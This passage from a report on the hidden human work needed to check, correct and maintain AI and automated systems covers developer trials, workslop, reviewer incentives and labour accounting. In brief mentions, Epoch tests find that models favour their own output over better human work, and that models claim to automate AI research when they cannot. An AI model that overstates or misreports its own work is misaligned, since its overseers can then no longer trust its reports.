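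Some of the lost time can't be seen in the finished code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and solved it by hand. Measuring this work by counting corrections to accepted code would leave out that hour.

The trial was a hard test for the tools because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers knew them well. There was moderate evidence that AI slowed the developers most on the kinds of task they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn that the result does not show that AI slows most developers.

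METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut these ten developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimate is a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero change.

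METR calls the new data "very weak evidence" because some developers and tasks are missing from it. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided problems that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. The experiment probably missed some of the largest time savings, so METR thinks the true speedup is likely to be higher. METR's estimate for the original developers changed from a slowdown to a speedup, although *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes it as "essentially unchanged".

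The developers did have some idea of where AI would help. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers seem better at choosing tasks for AI than at judging how much time it saves them.

This is a reason to be careful with surveys. In a METR survey published in May 2026, the median reported increase was threefold for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for the value of the work (METR, 2026). METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial. The tools had improved a great deal by then, so these answers may be more accurate than those the developers in the trial gave in 2025, but those developers were wrong even about whether AI had helped.

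### Repair passed to a colleague

An experiment that times individual tasks can't show what happens after someone sends poor work to a colleague. In 2025 the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab studied this by surveying 1,150 full-time American desk workers online about *workslop*, which BetterUp defines as AI-generated content that looks good but lacks substance. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports that the researchers described workslop to respondents without using the word, which at least avoided prompting them with a catchy label.

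Forty per cent of respondents said they had received workslop in the past month. Just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level, according to Fortune (2025), while 18% of respondents had received it from people who reported to them and 16% from managers or others above them. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 53% of employees admit to sending it at least some of the time.

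Respondents reported spending an average of 1 hour 51 minutes on each instance of workslop, according to one BetterUp page, about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work. On those figures, the sender could have done the job properly in about 90 minutes. Even if the tool produced the workslop instantly, the company lost about 20 minutes, while the sender appeared to have saved 90.

BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month for each employee who receives it, or about $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000. The annual figure assumes that 40% of employees receive workslop, as BetterUp's infographic explains.

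These figures are rough because respondents had to remember how long each repair took and judge whether a colleague had used AI. People also sent each other poor work before AI, and the survey has no earlier data for comparison. A count of bad documents also leaves out the time people saved on AI-assisted work that was good enough that nobody remarked on it.

The main 2026 figure for rework comes from Workday (2026), which sells software for managing staff and finances. It reports that fixing mistakes, rewriting content and double-checking output used up nearly 40% of the time employees saved with AI. ERP Today's *Workday Research Finds AI Productivity Gains Are Lost to Rework* reports that Workday and the research firm Hanover Research surveyed 3,200 employees and business leaders.

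If AI saves someone ten hours and four are lost to rework, six hours remain, so the result is more positive than its headline suggests. Workday also found that only 14% of workers consistently had a net gain after rework. The two findings are compatible if many people gain in some weeks and lose in others, or if a minority gains a lot. Both rely on people's reports of their own time, and nobody timed the work. Workday also has a commercial interest, since it blames "generic tools" and sells more specialised ones.

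### What the logs add

Computer logs don't rely on people's memory. Software teams keep detailed ones because a developer normally submits each change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before it joins the main code. *Vibe Coding* reports that by May 2026, the analytics company Faros AI had collected such records for 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. The gains for individual developers had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains.

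The logs support the idea that AI moves work from the person who writes the code to the people who review it and deal with its faults. They don't show that teams lost time overall, because that depends on how much reviewing they did before. Suppose AI helps a team produce 20% more code, worth 40 hours of work a week, while its review time grows by 80%. Before counting any extra bugs, a team that used to spend 20 hours a week on review now spends 36 and gains 24 hours overall. A team that used to spend 60 hours now spends 108 and loses eight hours overall.

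Other explanations are possible, since the teams were not randomly assigned to use AI and other things may have changed over the same period. Logged "review time" can also include the time a change spent waiting, not just the time someone spent reading it.

If a company's plans still assume the amount of code that people wrote by hand, the extra reviewing is part of the compensation load.

### What newer models have overtaken

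The 19% slowdown and the 44% acceptance rate come from tests of early-2025 tools, and neither is a good estimate for late-2026 models. The workslop figures are also from 2025, but they depend on people's habits as well as on the tools. Better models make it easier for people to send colleagues sound work, but also to send work they haven't read.

People still need to check the output of AI tools. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports tests of six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A company that chose between them on benchmarks alone could have much more to correct than it expected.

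Each score is the share of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee's work. In October, when the leading models averaged 65%, Hong and colleagues explained that such a score still means a failed task, because a person has to find and fix each mistake. A rise from 65% to 82% roughly halves the number of points to fix, but it may not halve the time spent looking for them, because the checker still has to read everything to find out which points are wrong.

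Having a model check its own output may not help much. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes another Epoch test, in which models had to invent a new way of training AI. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the improvement that human researchers had made.

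Epoch is a single research organisation with demanding standards, and a firm with more routine work would probably find more tasks that models can complete. Epoch itself found one such task, basic chart-making, which it dropped from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Why careful review can become more expensive

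Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two professors at the Wharton business school, argue that as AI makes fewer mistakes, it may become harder to get people to check its output properly. They call this the *human-AI contracting paradox*.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) sets out the argument formally. An employer gives a reviewer AI output that is wrong with probability *p*. Careful checking takes effort, which the employer can't observe, and the reviewer can always pass the output on unread. The employer pays according to whether the final output is correct, and the reviewer does whatever leaves them best off, counting both pay and effort.

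The reviewer's effort changes the result only when the AI has made a mistake. If mistakes are rare, a reviewer who is paid for each correct output can approve everything without reading it and still collect nearly all the pay. To make checking worthwhile, the employer has to pay more for each correct output.

Suppose a careful check takes the reviewer $2 worth of effort and catches every error, and each missed error costs the employer $500. The employer pays the reviewer a bonus for each correct document. If *p* is the probability that a document contains an error, checking raises the reviewer's expected bonus by *p* times the full bonus. The bonus must therefore be at least $2 divided by *p* to make checking worthwhile for the reviewer.

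| AI error rate | Smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile | Expected loss prevented per document |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | $50 |
| 1% | $200 | $5 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $0.50 |

At an error rate of 10%, the employer pays $20 per document to prevent an expected loss of $50. At 1%, checking is still worth doing, since $2 of effort prevents an expected loss of $5, but the employer would have to pay $200 to get it done. A sensible employer would then give up on careful review, even though both sides could gain from it. At 0.1%, checking is no longer worth even the $2 of effort.

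Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises linearly with accuracy and the reviewer is risk-neutral, the required payment grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. For more elaborate payment schemes, the lower bound rises more slowly but still grows without limit as errors become rarer.

The argument depends most on the assumption that pay is tied only to the accuracy of the output. It still applies when employers use ordinary spot checks, because most of the documents checked were right before the reviewer saw them, but it doesn't apply when they plant errors. If an employer inserts a known mistake into 5% of documents and pays $50 for each one the reviewer corrects, careful checking earns an average of $2.50 per document for $2 of effort, however rarely the AI itself is wrong. The employer pays $2.50 instead of $200. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted mistakes from real ones, so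 Yin and colleagues suggest reusing errors the AI has made in the past.

The model also assumes that pay can't fall below zero. In the example, a $200 fine for each missed error would motivate the reviewer as strongly as a $200 bonus for each correct document and would cost the employer far less, but few employees would accept such terms.

This theory about incentives fits people paid by the item, such as data labellers, quite well. It fits salaried nurses and engineers less well, because they don't earn a bonus for each correct document and may check carefully out of professional pride or fear of causing harm. In its summary of the research, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative doubts that professional norms alone can sustain attention when AI rarely fails. It expects some employers to delay adopting better AI, others to rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, and others to prefer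 a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

Motivation may not be enough to make people catch an AI's errors. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) asked 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses to review ten past intensive-care cases, with and without an AI's predictions, and rate how worried they were about each patient. They did 53% to 67% better with the AI when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading, even on cases that nurses handled easily alone. Participants did not reliably recognise when the AI was wrong. Morey and colleagues say that the worse performance did not come from a lack of effort, and a bonus would not have helped them spot the errors.

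Habit can also make errors harder to catch. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes research in which people relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers. When it later gave wrong answers, they were less able to spot even obvious errors.

Volume also affects how many errors get through. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on limiting the amount of AI output that people must approve, notes that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets. In its example, an agency halves its error rate but still approves 50% more harmful applications because AI has tripled the number it receives.

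### When checking pays

AI tools can be worth using even if their output is imperfect, because checking an answer is often much quicker than producing it and people don't have to check every answer equally closely. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when an AI was confident. The best policy in their study was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leave the uncertain ones to people. This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Bastani and Cachon's research similarly supports using tools with predictable weaknesses, because reviewers then know where to look for errors.

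Automated tests can do some of the checking, especially for code, but they catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, by the security company Endor Labs, reports a trial in which 64.8% of the AI's solutions worked but only 36.9% passed the security tests. At least 27.9% of the solutions therefore worked but were insecure. A team that ran only the functional tests would have left those flaws for someone else to find.

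Some net savings are well documented. Becker and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which developers finished coding tasks 56% and 21% faster with AI. The tasks were artificial. In one experiment, developers built a very simple web server that had to pass tests they could see. Such a task suits AI well because it is self-contained and developers can check much of the output by running the tests.

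Whether a tool saves time on a particular task depends on a few quantities that a user can estimate. Suppose an analyst needs 40 minutes to draw a chart by hand. With AI, it takes three minutes to describe the chart and six to check it against the spreadsheet. Eight charts in ten are acceptable, and the analyst discards the other two and draws them by hand. The average time per chart is 3 + 6 + (0.2 × 40), or 17 minutes, a saving of 23. In general, the tool saves the user time if asking and checking together take less than the success rate multiplied by the time the job takes by hand. Here that is nine minutes against 32. (A full account of labour has more terms, such as upkeep.)

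Suppose the figures come from a dozen reports instead of one spreadsheet, and the analyst has to look up each figure again to check it. If checking takes 30 minutes instead of six, the average rises to 41 minutes and the tool takes more time than it saves, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

Errors that the check misses add to the total. If one chart in 50 goes out with a wrong figure and a colleague spends two hours fixing it, that adds 2.4 minutes per chart, and the spreadsheet version still saves more than 20 minutes. If the analyst instead sends every chart without checking, two in ten are wrong, and colleagues spend an average of 24 minutes on repairs per chart sent. The total is then 27 minutes per chart instead of about 19, but only three of those minutes appear on the analyst's timesheet.

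## Measuring the load in hours, cases and cost

An analyst can time every step of drawing a chart. In a larger process, several departments and suppliers share the work, so the hours are much harder to add up.

### The autonomy coefficient

The simplest measure of how far a system depends on people is the autonomy coefficient, α. *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth, 2025) defines it as the share of all decisions that the AI makes alone.

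They designed the measure to expose companies that sell human labour as AI, which they call "Human-Instead-of-AI". By their rule, any system marketed as an AI product fails if its α is below 0.5, and a healthy one should settle between 0.8 and 1. They tested the rule on a single case. The original system had an α of 0.38, and people's time made up more than 90% of the resources used to make decisions. The developers could not release its successor until its α reached 0.8. The new system scored 0.45 at first and passed with 0.85 after three rounds of re-engineering.

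A company can usually calculate α from its logs, and a very low value is a good reason to question a claim of full automation. But the two headline values measure different things. The 0.38 is the share of live decisions that the software made alone. The 0.85 comes from a trial in which people decided each case without seeing the software's answer, so it means the software agreed with them 85% of the time. Once such a system is live, nobody knows in advance which 15% of its answers a person would have disputed, so those answers go through unless someone checks them all.

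The 90% figure isn't good evidence of failure either. Suppose each decision costs one cent in computing, plus $1 if a person has to make it. At α = 0.85, 100 decisions cost $1 in computing and $15 in labour, so labour is 94% of the cost even though the system passes the test.

More seriously, α counts decisions rather than hours, so it misleads in the same way as the invoice software's 95%. Mairittha and colleagues also count a decision as the AI's own if people review it only afterwards or from time to time. A company could therefore double the hours it spends on review without changing α.

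A low α does not always mean that a system has failed, either. Suppose software marks suspicious areas on X-rays and a radiologist signs off every image, taking six minutes per image instead of ten. The software decides nothing alone, so α is zero, but it saves 40% of the radiologist's time. Mairittha and colleagues accept that their threshold may not suit medicine or aviation. It may also not suit other tools that prepare work for a person to finish, even when lives don't depend on them.

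### Adding up the hours

Canale's labour account measures hours instead. The invoice company can show how it works, with a few more invented figures.

The account starts with the number of cases, λ (lambda), which is 2,000 invoices a week. A share *q* of them, here 5%, goes to people as exceptions. Each exception takes an average of *hE* hours, counting everyone's time from finding out what is wrong to closing the case. Clerks spend an average of 36 minutes on each exception. Purchasing staff also spend nine hours a week ringing suppliers about the same 100 invoices, which adds 5.4 minutes per invoice and brings *hE* to 41.4 minutes.

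The other 95% of invoices still need some attention. *hR* is the average time people spend reviewing a case that the software handles by its normal route, including signatures and random audits. The finance manager spends two hours a week approving large payments, or about four seconds for each of the 1,900 ordinary invoices.

*hW* is the time people spend on correction and rework, averaged over all cases. The clerks spend four hours a week removing duplicates and correcting wrong payments, which averages 0.12 minutes per invoice. Unnoticed errors add nothing to *hW*, so a low figure does not prove that the software is accurate.

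That leaves upkeep, *B*, the recurring work that doesn't belong to any one case. A contractor spends five hours a week keeping the supplier codes up to date. The total, *L*, is:

**L = λ × [q × hE + (1 − q) × hR + hW] + B**

For the invoice company, the part in brackets comes to 2.25 minutes. Over 2,000 invoices, that is 75 hours, and upkeep adds 5 more, for a total of 80. Processing everything by hand took about 123 hours. If none of the extra tasks existed before the software, it has cut the labour by 35%.

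This total is the residual work. To find the compensation load, the company has to check which of these hours its own figures include. Suppose its report on the software counts only the clerks' work on exceptions and the manager's approvals:

| Work | Term | Hours a week | Cost per hour | Weekly cost | In the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks resolve exceptions | *hE* | 60 | $30 | $1,800 | Yes |
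| Purchasing staff ring suppliers | *hE* | 9 | $40 | $360 | No |
| Manager approves large payments | *hR* | 2 | $70 | $140 | Yes |
| Clerks correct payments | *hW* | 4 | $30 | $120 | No |
| Contractor updates supplier codes | *B* | 5 | $100 | $500 | No |
| Total | | 80 | | $2,920 | |

The load is 18 hours a week, or about half a minute per invoice. The table also shows why a saving in hours may not be the same as a saving in money. By hand, the work took 123 hours of clerks' time and cost $3,700. The cost of labour has fallen by only 21% because some of the remaining work needs more expensive people. The company also has to pay for the software.

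*B* excludes one-off installation. *MatHarness* (2026), a paper on AI agents for materials research, similarly separates one-time fixes, which people turn into reusable instructions for the agents, from the oversight that every run needs. Combining them would make the agents look more dependent on people than they will be in later runs. The separation is reasonable as long as the fixes last.

The terms can also affect one another. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation* (2026) tests a method that lets software decide cases alone only when recent audits give enough evidence that this is safe. On one set of transactions, auditing 5% of the automated decisions left people reviewing 27.0% of all cases. Auditing 10% reduced the total to 23.2%, probably because the extra evidence allowed the software to decide more cases alone. At higher rates the audits added more work than they saved,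 and the total rose to 29.5% with 20% audited and 37.6% with 30%. A manager who cut *hR* by auditing less could therefore raise *q* by a larger amount.

### Why a few cases can hold much of the labour

The exceptions' share of the original labour, φ (phi), equals their share of cases multiplied by how long they took relative to the average case. In Canale's earlier example, φ is 20% × 2, or 40%. If exceptions take 50% longer after automation, they use 60% of the original hours, so automation saves at most 40%, even if the software handles every other case perfectly.

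Canale proves that φ is at least *q* whenever harder cases are at least as likely as easier ones to go to people. Most systems probably meet this condition, since they pass on the cases they cannot handle.

A company with good records can estimate φ before it buys the software by applying the proposed routing rule to old cases and adding up the time they took. It can't learn from those records how long the exceptions will take once the software is in use, because people may work faster with its help, or slower if it gives them an error message and they have to start again.

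### The residual-work threshold

Managers often start with a target, such as halving the labour. The account can be rearranged to show whether the target is possible. If the old process had no upkeep, the labour falls by at least a fraction *d* only when:

**φ × η + (1 − φ) × μ + r + b ≤ 1 − d**

Here η (eta) is the time an exception takes now divided by the time it took before, and μ (mu) is the same ratio for an ordinary case. Rework is *r* and upkeep is *b*, both as shares of the original labour. The right-hand side is a budget, and each term on the left uses up part of it.

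Exceptions took 49% of the invoice company's original labour. They now take 15% longer, including the purchasing calls, so they alone use 56% of the original labour. The company could not halve its labour even if it eliminated all review, rework and upkeep. To halve it, the company would have to reduce the number of exceptions or resolve them faster.

Canale has a more ambitious target of cutting at least 80% of the labour in corporate project reviews by September 2033. In the paper's main illustration, exceptions account for 47% of the original labour. To meet the target, people would have to resolve exceptions in less than 43% of the time they used to take, even if all other work took no time.

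That illustration covers nine groups of reviewers, who fill 140 full-time posts. People keep the same 23% of cases in all four versions. If exceptions take half as long as before and ordinary review is light, the groups need about 44 posts. If exceptions take as long as before and there is some upkeep, they need 85, and a little rework raises this to 89. If exceptions take 50% longer than before, with heavier review, rework and upkeep, they need 169, more than the original 140. Canale chose the synthetic inputs to show how the arithmetic behaves, and nobody measured them in a company. They still prove that a manager can't tell from the share of cases automated whether total work has gone up or down.

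### A route on which the work increases

Volume matters too, because upkeep can take as many hours for a few cases as for many. In another synthetic example, Canale considers a team that reviews two kinds of project, 95 that build new software and five that connect existing systems. Each review takes an average of 24 hours by hand. The new system needs 66 hours of upkeep a month for each route.

On the small route, 60% of reviews are exceptions, which still take 33.6 hours each. An ordinary review takes 2.4 hours, and rework adds half an hour per case. The monthly total is 5 × (0.6 × 33.6 + 0.4 × 2.4 + 0.5) + 66, or 174.1 hours. The five reviews took 120 hours by hand, so the work has risen by 45%.

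The large route has fewer exceptions, and its work falls from 2,280 hours to about 820. The team's total labour falls by 59%, so a manager who saw only that figure would miss the increase on the small route.

Upkeep causes most of the trouble on the small route. Without it, the route would take about 108 hours, a saving of 10%. Each automated review saves about 2.4 hours, so the route would need 28 reviews a month to offset its 66 hours of upkeep. With 95 a month, it would save 7%. A company in this position could leave the small route manual or find a way for both routes to share the same upkeep.

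### Getting the figures

The inventory of tasks shows what to measure. Most of the figures require an identifier that stays with each case as it moves between departments. For example, if purchasing staff note the invoice number when they ring a supplier, the company can include the length of the call in the time spent on that exception.

Timesheets work well for tasks that fill an hour or more, but people rarely record a two-minute correction. For short, frequent tasks, *time sampling* is more reliable. An investigator prompts staff at random moments to say what they are doing. If the two clerks answer 400 prompts over several weeks and are correcting payments at 20 of them, this task takes about 5% of their 80 paid hours a week, or four hours. With that many prompts, the true figure is probably between two and six hours. The ten-minute task on Friday might not come up at all in 400 prompts,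 so it should be timed directly.

Contractors' invoices may give hours, but many give only a fee or a number of items. If a supplier bills for 3,000 checks and a sample shows that each takes 90 seconds, the work comes to 75 hours. If the supplier won't provide a sample, the company should mark the hours as unknown. Canale insists that missing supplier hours should not be counted as zero, and that a small in-house headcount can't be used in their place.

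Machines often record when customers start and finish using them, so a business can measure customers' time without timesheets. A shop could use the time between the first scan and the payment at its self-checkouts. If 1,000 customers a day take two minutes each, they spend about 33 hours a day there. Some of that isn't extra work, because customers would also have to unload their baskets at an ordinary till, so the shop should time the same steps at both. It is also better to report customers' hours on a separate line than to convert them into money, because there is no agreed price for a shopper's time.

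The baseline is the easiest figure to lose, because nobody can time the old process once the company has replaced it. People's memories of how long it took are a weak substitute. The company should therefore measure the old process before it installs the software, and use the same definition of a finished case when it measures the new one.

A measure of the load should also allow for changes in volume. If the invoice company's business shrank to 1,500 similar invoices a week, its 80 hours would fall to about 61 without any improvement in the software. The five hours of upkeep would stay the same, and only the other 75 would shrink with volume. Canale recommends reporting both the hours people worked and the hours that a standard mix of cases would need.

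A payroll total can mislead in the opposite direction if people fill the time they save with new work. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) simulates this. In one of its teams, AI takes over just under a fifth of the hours, but people spend most of the freed time checking the AI's output, handling cases it can't resolve and identifying vulnerable people. Everyone is still almost fully occupied. This is a model's forecast, but a real team like it would show almost no change in paid hours. Recording hours under a separate code for each kind of work would show how the work had changed.

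Published exception rates can provide a rough check. Ardent Partners' *State of ePayables (Part Nine)* (2026) puts the average for invoices at 18.4%, far above the invented company's 5%. These rates don't measure how long each exception takes, so they can't replace a company's own timings.

### Toil

Some companies already measure part of this work. At Google, *site reliability engineers*, who keep the company's online services running, use the word *toil* for work that is manual, repetitive and possible to automate, that leaves no lasting improvement, and that grows in step with the service. *Eliminating Toil*, a chapter in Google's handbook for these engineers, limits toil to 50% of each engineer's time. The rest should go to projects that reduce future toil or add features.

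Toil and compensation load only partly overlap. If a team records its toil and budgets for it, the work is no longer hidden and doesn't count as load. Some of the load, such as deciding whether a change of bank details looks suspicious, takes too much judgement to count as toil. But Google warns that if a badly designed service keeps producing alerts that need careful human judgement, handling them is still toil until someone redesigns the service.

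The follow-up chapter, also called *Eliminating Toil*, recommends measuring toil in minutes or hours before, during and after any attempt to reduce it. The figures should allow for the effort of switching between tasks, which a simple count of minutes leaves out. Google also notes that toil from routine requests easily goes unnoticed when a team shares it evenly, because users get what they asked for and no engineer is overwhelmed.

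Harvieux (2020), in *Identifying and tracking toil using SRE principles*, describes two groups of Google engineers, in Sydney and in Mountain View, California, who looked after the same data service. The Sydney engineers were frustrated that their Californian colleagues never finished promised projects. A Sydney engineer who visited found that developers were interrupting the Californians all day, in person and by instant message. The two groups met regularly, but these requests left no record, so the Sydney engineers had not known how many there were.

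The team began requiring a written ticket for every request. Changing people's habits took three months, after which the two offices could share the work and see which problems recurred. Harvieux suggests recording only the type of work, who did it and whether it took less than an hour, some hours or days of hands-on time. Asking for more detail would add to the engineers' work and make them feel micromanaged.

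Surveys take less effort but are less exact. Google's quarterly surveys found that its engineers spent an average of about 33% of their time on toil. Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026) gives a median of 34% for the wider industry, based on 418 survey responses from July and August 2025. A later Catchpoint post about the results, *SRE Report* (2026), gives the previous year's median as 20%.

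A jump of 14 points in one year is hard to trust, because both figures are people's own estimates and a different mix of respondents could explain some of the change. The jump also seems inconsistent with another result, in which 49% said that AI had reduced their toil, 35% saw no change and 16% said that AI had increased it. The two results could both be right if other work added toil faster than AI removed it, but the survey can't show whether that happened.

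The split by rank is more useful for planning a measurement. Sixty per cent of directors said AI had reduced toil, compared with 38% of engineers who don't manage anyone. Catchpoint, which sells monitoring software, suggests managers see the faster summaries while engineers do the checking. If so, a company that asks only its managers will probably underestimate the load.

### How missing hours inflate productivity

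Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it in *Productivity Measures*. Leaving out some of those hours makes the result too high.

The invoice company took 123 hours to process 2,000 invoices by hand, or 16.3 an hour. Its report on the software counts 62 hours for the same number, or 32.3 an hour, so productivity appears to have doubled. Counting all 80 hours worked, the rate is 25 an hour, a rise of 54%. That is a large improvement, but nearly half of the reported gain comes from leaving out 18 hours of work.

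When an American factory replaces its own employees with workers from a staffing agency, official statistics count the agency workers as a service the factory buys, not as part of its labour. Dey, Houseman and Polivka (2007), in *Outsourcing to Staffing Services*, estimated that the number of agency workers in manufacturing grew from about 419,000 in 1989 to more than 1.4 million in 2000. Official manufacturing employment fell by 4.1% over those years, but it rose by 1.4% with the agency workers included. The omission added about half a percentage point a year to measured productivity growth, or 14% of the total.

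The error reversed in the recession that followed. Factories cut agency workers first, so official hours fell less than true hours, and measured productivity growth from 2000 to 2001 was 1.2 points too low. *Manufacturers’ Outsourcing to Temporary Help Services*, by the same researchers, found a similar pattern after 2007, and productivity growth was overstated on balance between 2007 and 2015.

A company that leaves a constant hidden load out of its hours will overstate its productivity every year but get the trend about right. BLS saw a similar pattern when it changed its method in 2022 to take fuller account of the unpaid extra hours that salaried employees work. According to its paper *A New Methodology for Estimating Hours Worked for U.S. Labor Productivity Measurement*, the change raised total hours by about 2.8% but barely altered their long-run growth. If the hidden load is growing,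 however, the system will appear to improve faster than it really does.

Both examples show that careful statisticians can miss hours of work for years when the workers are on another employer's payroll or the time is unpaid. However, neither example concerns automation, and both involve far more workers than any one automated system does.

### Errors to avoid

A company can easily count the same work twice when several departments send in figures. A contractor's hour may appear on the contractor's bill and again in the timesheets of the department that hired them. When a reviewer sends a project back and it returns a month later, the company can count the second review as a new case or as rework on the old one, but not both. For specialists who support several systems, Canale suggests dividing their hours by a fixed rule and keeping an "unallocated" category for time that nobody can attribute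 to a particular system.

An average can hide overworked people and unusually busy weeks. Among the Google engineers who averaged 33% toil, individual reports ranged from none to 80%. The invoice company's average of 80 hours a week could mean 60 hours in each of the first three weeks of the month and 140 in the last. Judging whether staff could cope at the peak requires figures for each person and each week.

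Dropping hard cases makes a system look better. Suppose the invoice company moves 40 awkward foreign invoices to a separate "special payments" desk. The software still handles 1,900 invoices, but out of 1,960 instead of 2,000, so its automation rate rises from 95% to 97%. Its exceptions fall by 40%, although people still handle the same 100 invoices. Automating only part of a job is fine if the company reports which cases it excluded and how long people spend on them.

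Targets can hide work. A company that rewards a high α can get one by letting the software act when it is less confident, which sends more errors to whoever handles complaints. Clerks under pressure to reduce logged exceptions may fix some without logging them, leaving the company knowing less about its system than before. A safer target covers total hours, including those of contractors and other departments, and also limits errors. This still misses unpaid work that people do in the evening to meet the target, so someone outside the line of management should ask about it.

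## Testing whether the system would fail without the work

An investigator can't tell from hours alone whether a system depends on a task, as with the ten-minute Friday deletions at the invoice company. To find out, the investigator has to know how the output would change if people stopped doing the task or had more of it than they could do.

An investigator can't observe the same Friday both with and without the clerk. To learn what would have happened without the clerk, the investigator has to run an experiment or a simulation, or find an occasion when people actually stopped doing the work.

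### Four tests

Before any test, the investigator should write down what the output must be and how quickly a substitute has to take over. If the investigator sets this standard afterwards, almost any result can pass. For the Friday deletions, the standard might be that no supplier receives the same payment twice and that any substitute starts in time for the bank's 4 p.m. deadline.

In a *withdrawal test*, people stop doing one task and everything else carries on. The system depends on the task if output falls below the standard and no substitute takes over in time. The test has to last long enough for the consequences to appear. Suppliers would soon ring about duplicate payments, but an out-of-date list of supplier codes might do no visible harm for months. Other people may also take over the task unnoticed. If the clerk stops deleting duplicates and someone in purchasing starts catching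 them, output still meets the standard only because the work has moved to purchasing.

In a *surge test*, people keep working while the load rises. If output falls below the standard because they can't keep up, the system depends on their work, even if they cope on an ordinary day. The extra cases should be difficult ones that arrive together, as they would in an outage. Doubling the number of easy invoices, for example, would add little to a clerk's work.

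In a *substitution test*, a colleague with suitable general training takes over the regular clerk's task with only the written instructions. If the colleague meets the standard, the company still needs somebody to do the work, but it doesn't have to be that clerk. If the colleague falls short or has to ring the clerk for help, the company depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Any questions the colleague asks are a good start on better instructions.

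The *loss of one key person* is a harsher test, because the person disappears without warning or arranged cover. Someone has to notice that the task exists, find a replacement and get the right passwords before the deadline. If output falls below the standard before this happens, the company depends on the missing person. Past holidays are easy to check, but people finish urgent work and brief colleagues before they go away, so a week of unexpected sick leave without problems is stronger evidence that the company can cope than a trouble-free two-week holiday.

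### Running the tests safely

The safest test is a simulation. For the Friday deletions, the clerk can save a copy of the payment file before editing it. Comparing the two versions shows what the bank would have paid if the clerk had not edited the file, and no supplier is affected. A simulation works well when the consequences of an uncorrected error are easy to predict, but less well when they depend on how customers would react.

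A partial trial applies the change to a few real cases. The company might stop checking payments under $200 for a month, since it can easily recover a small duplicate payment. But small trials can miss rare errors. If a task prevents one error in every 1,000 cases, a trial of 100 cases has about a 90% chance of showing no errors. The trial would need about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of showing at least one.

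A stop rule states in advance what result will end the trial and who has the authority to end it. For example, the company could stop the trial the first time a duplicate payment goes out, or as soon as ten exceptions have waited more than a day. The rule only works if the people who used to do the work can return to it at once. Canada's government didn't have that option because it had cut its pay advisers before Phoenix was running.

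Some tasks are too dangerous to stop as a test. A hospital shouldn't stop checking drugs to find out whether patients get the wrong ones. It can run the test in a simulator or training ward instead, or study occasions when staff stopped checking for other reasons.

### Content moderators in 2020

In March 2020, the pandemic kept many of the people who review posts for YouTube and Facebook away from their offices, so both companies relied more on software. The companies had never hidden that they employed reviewers, so much of the reviewers' work was declared.

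YouTube's software flags videos that may break its rules, and reviewers then judge many of them. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (YouTube, 2020) reports that reviewers clear millions of these videos in a normal quarter. When it had too few reviewers, YouTube chose to let the software remove videos that nobody had checked, rather than remove less and leave more harmful videos up.

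The table's removal figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and its appeal and reversal figures come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

| YouTube | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
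| Appeals as a share of removals | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

People appealed about the same share of removals as before, but they won twice as often. This suggests the software made more mistakes without reviewers. The appeals don't show how many, because nobody appealed the other 11 million removals.

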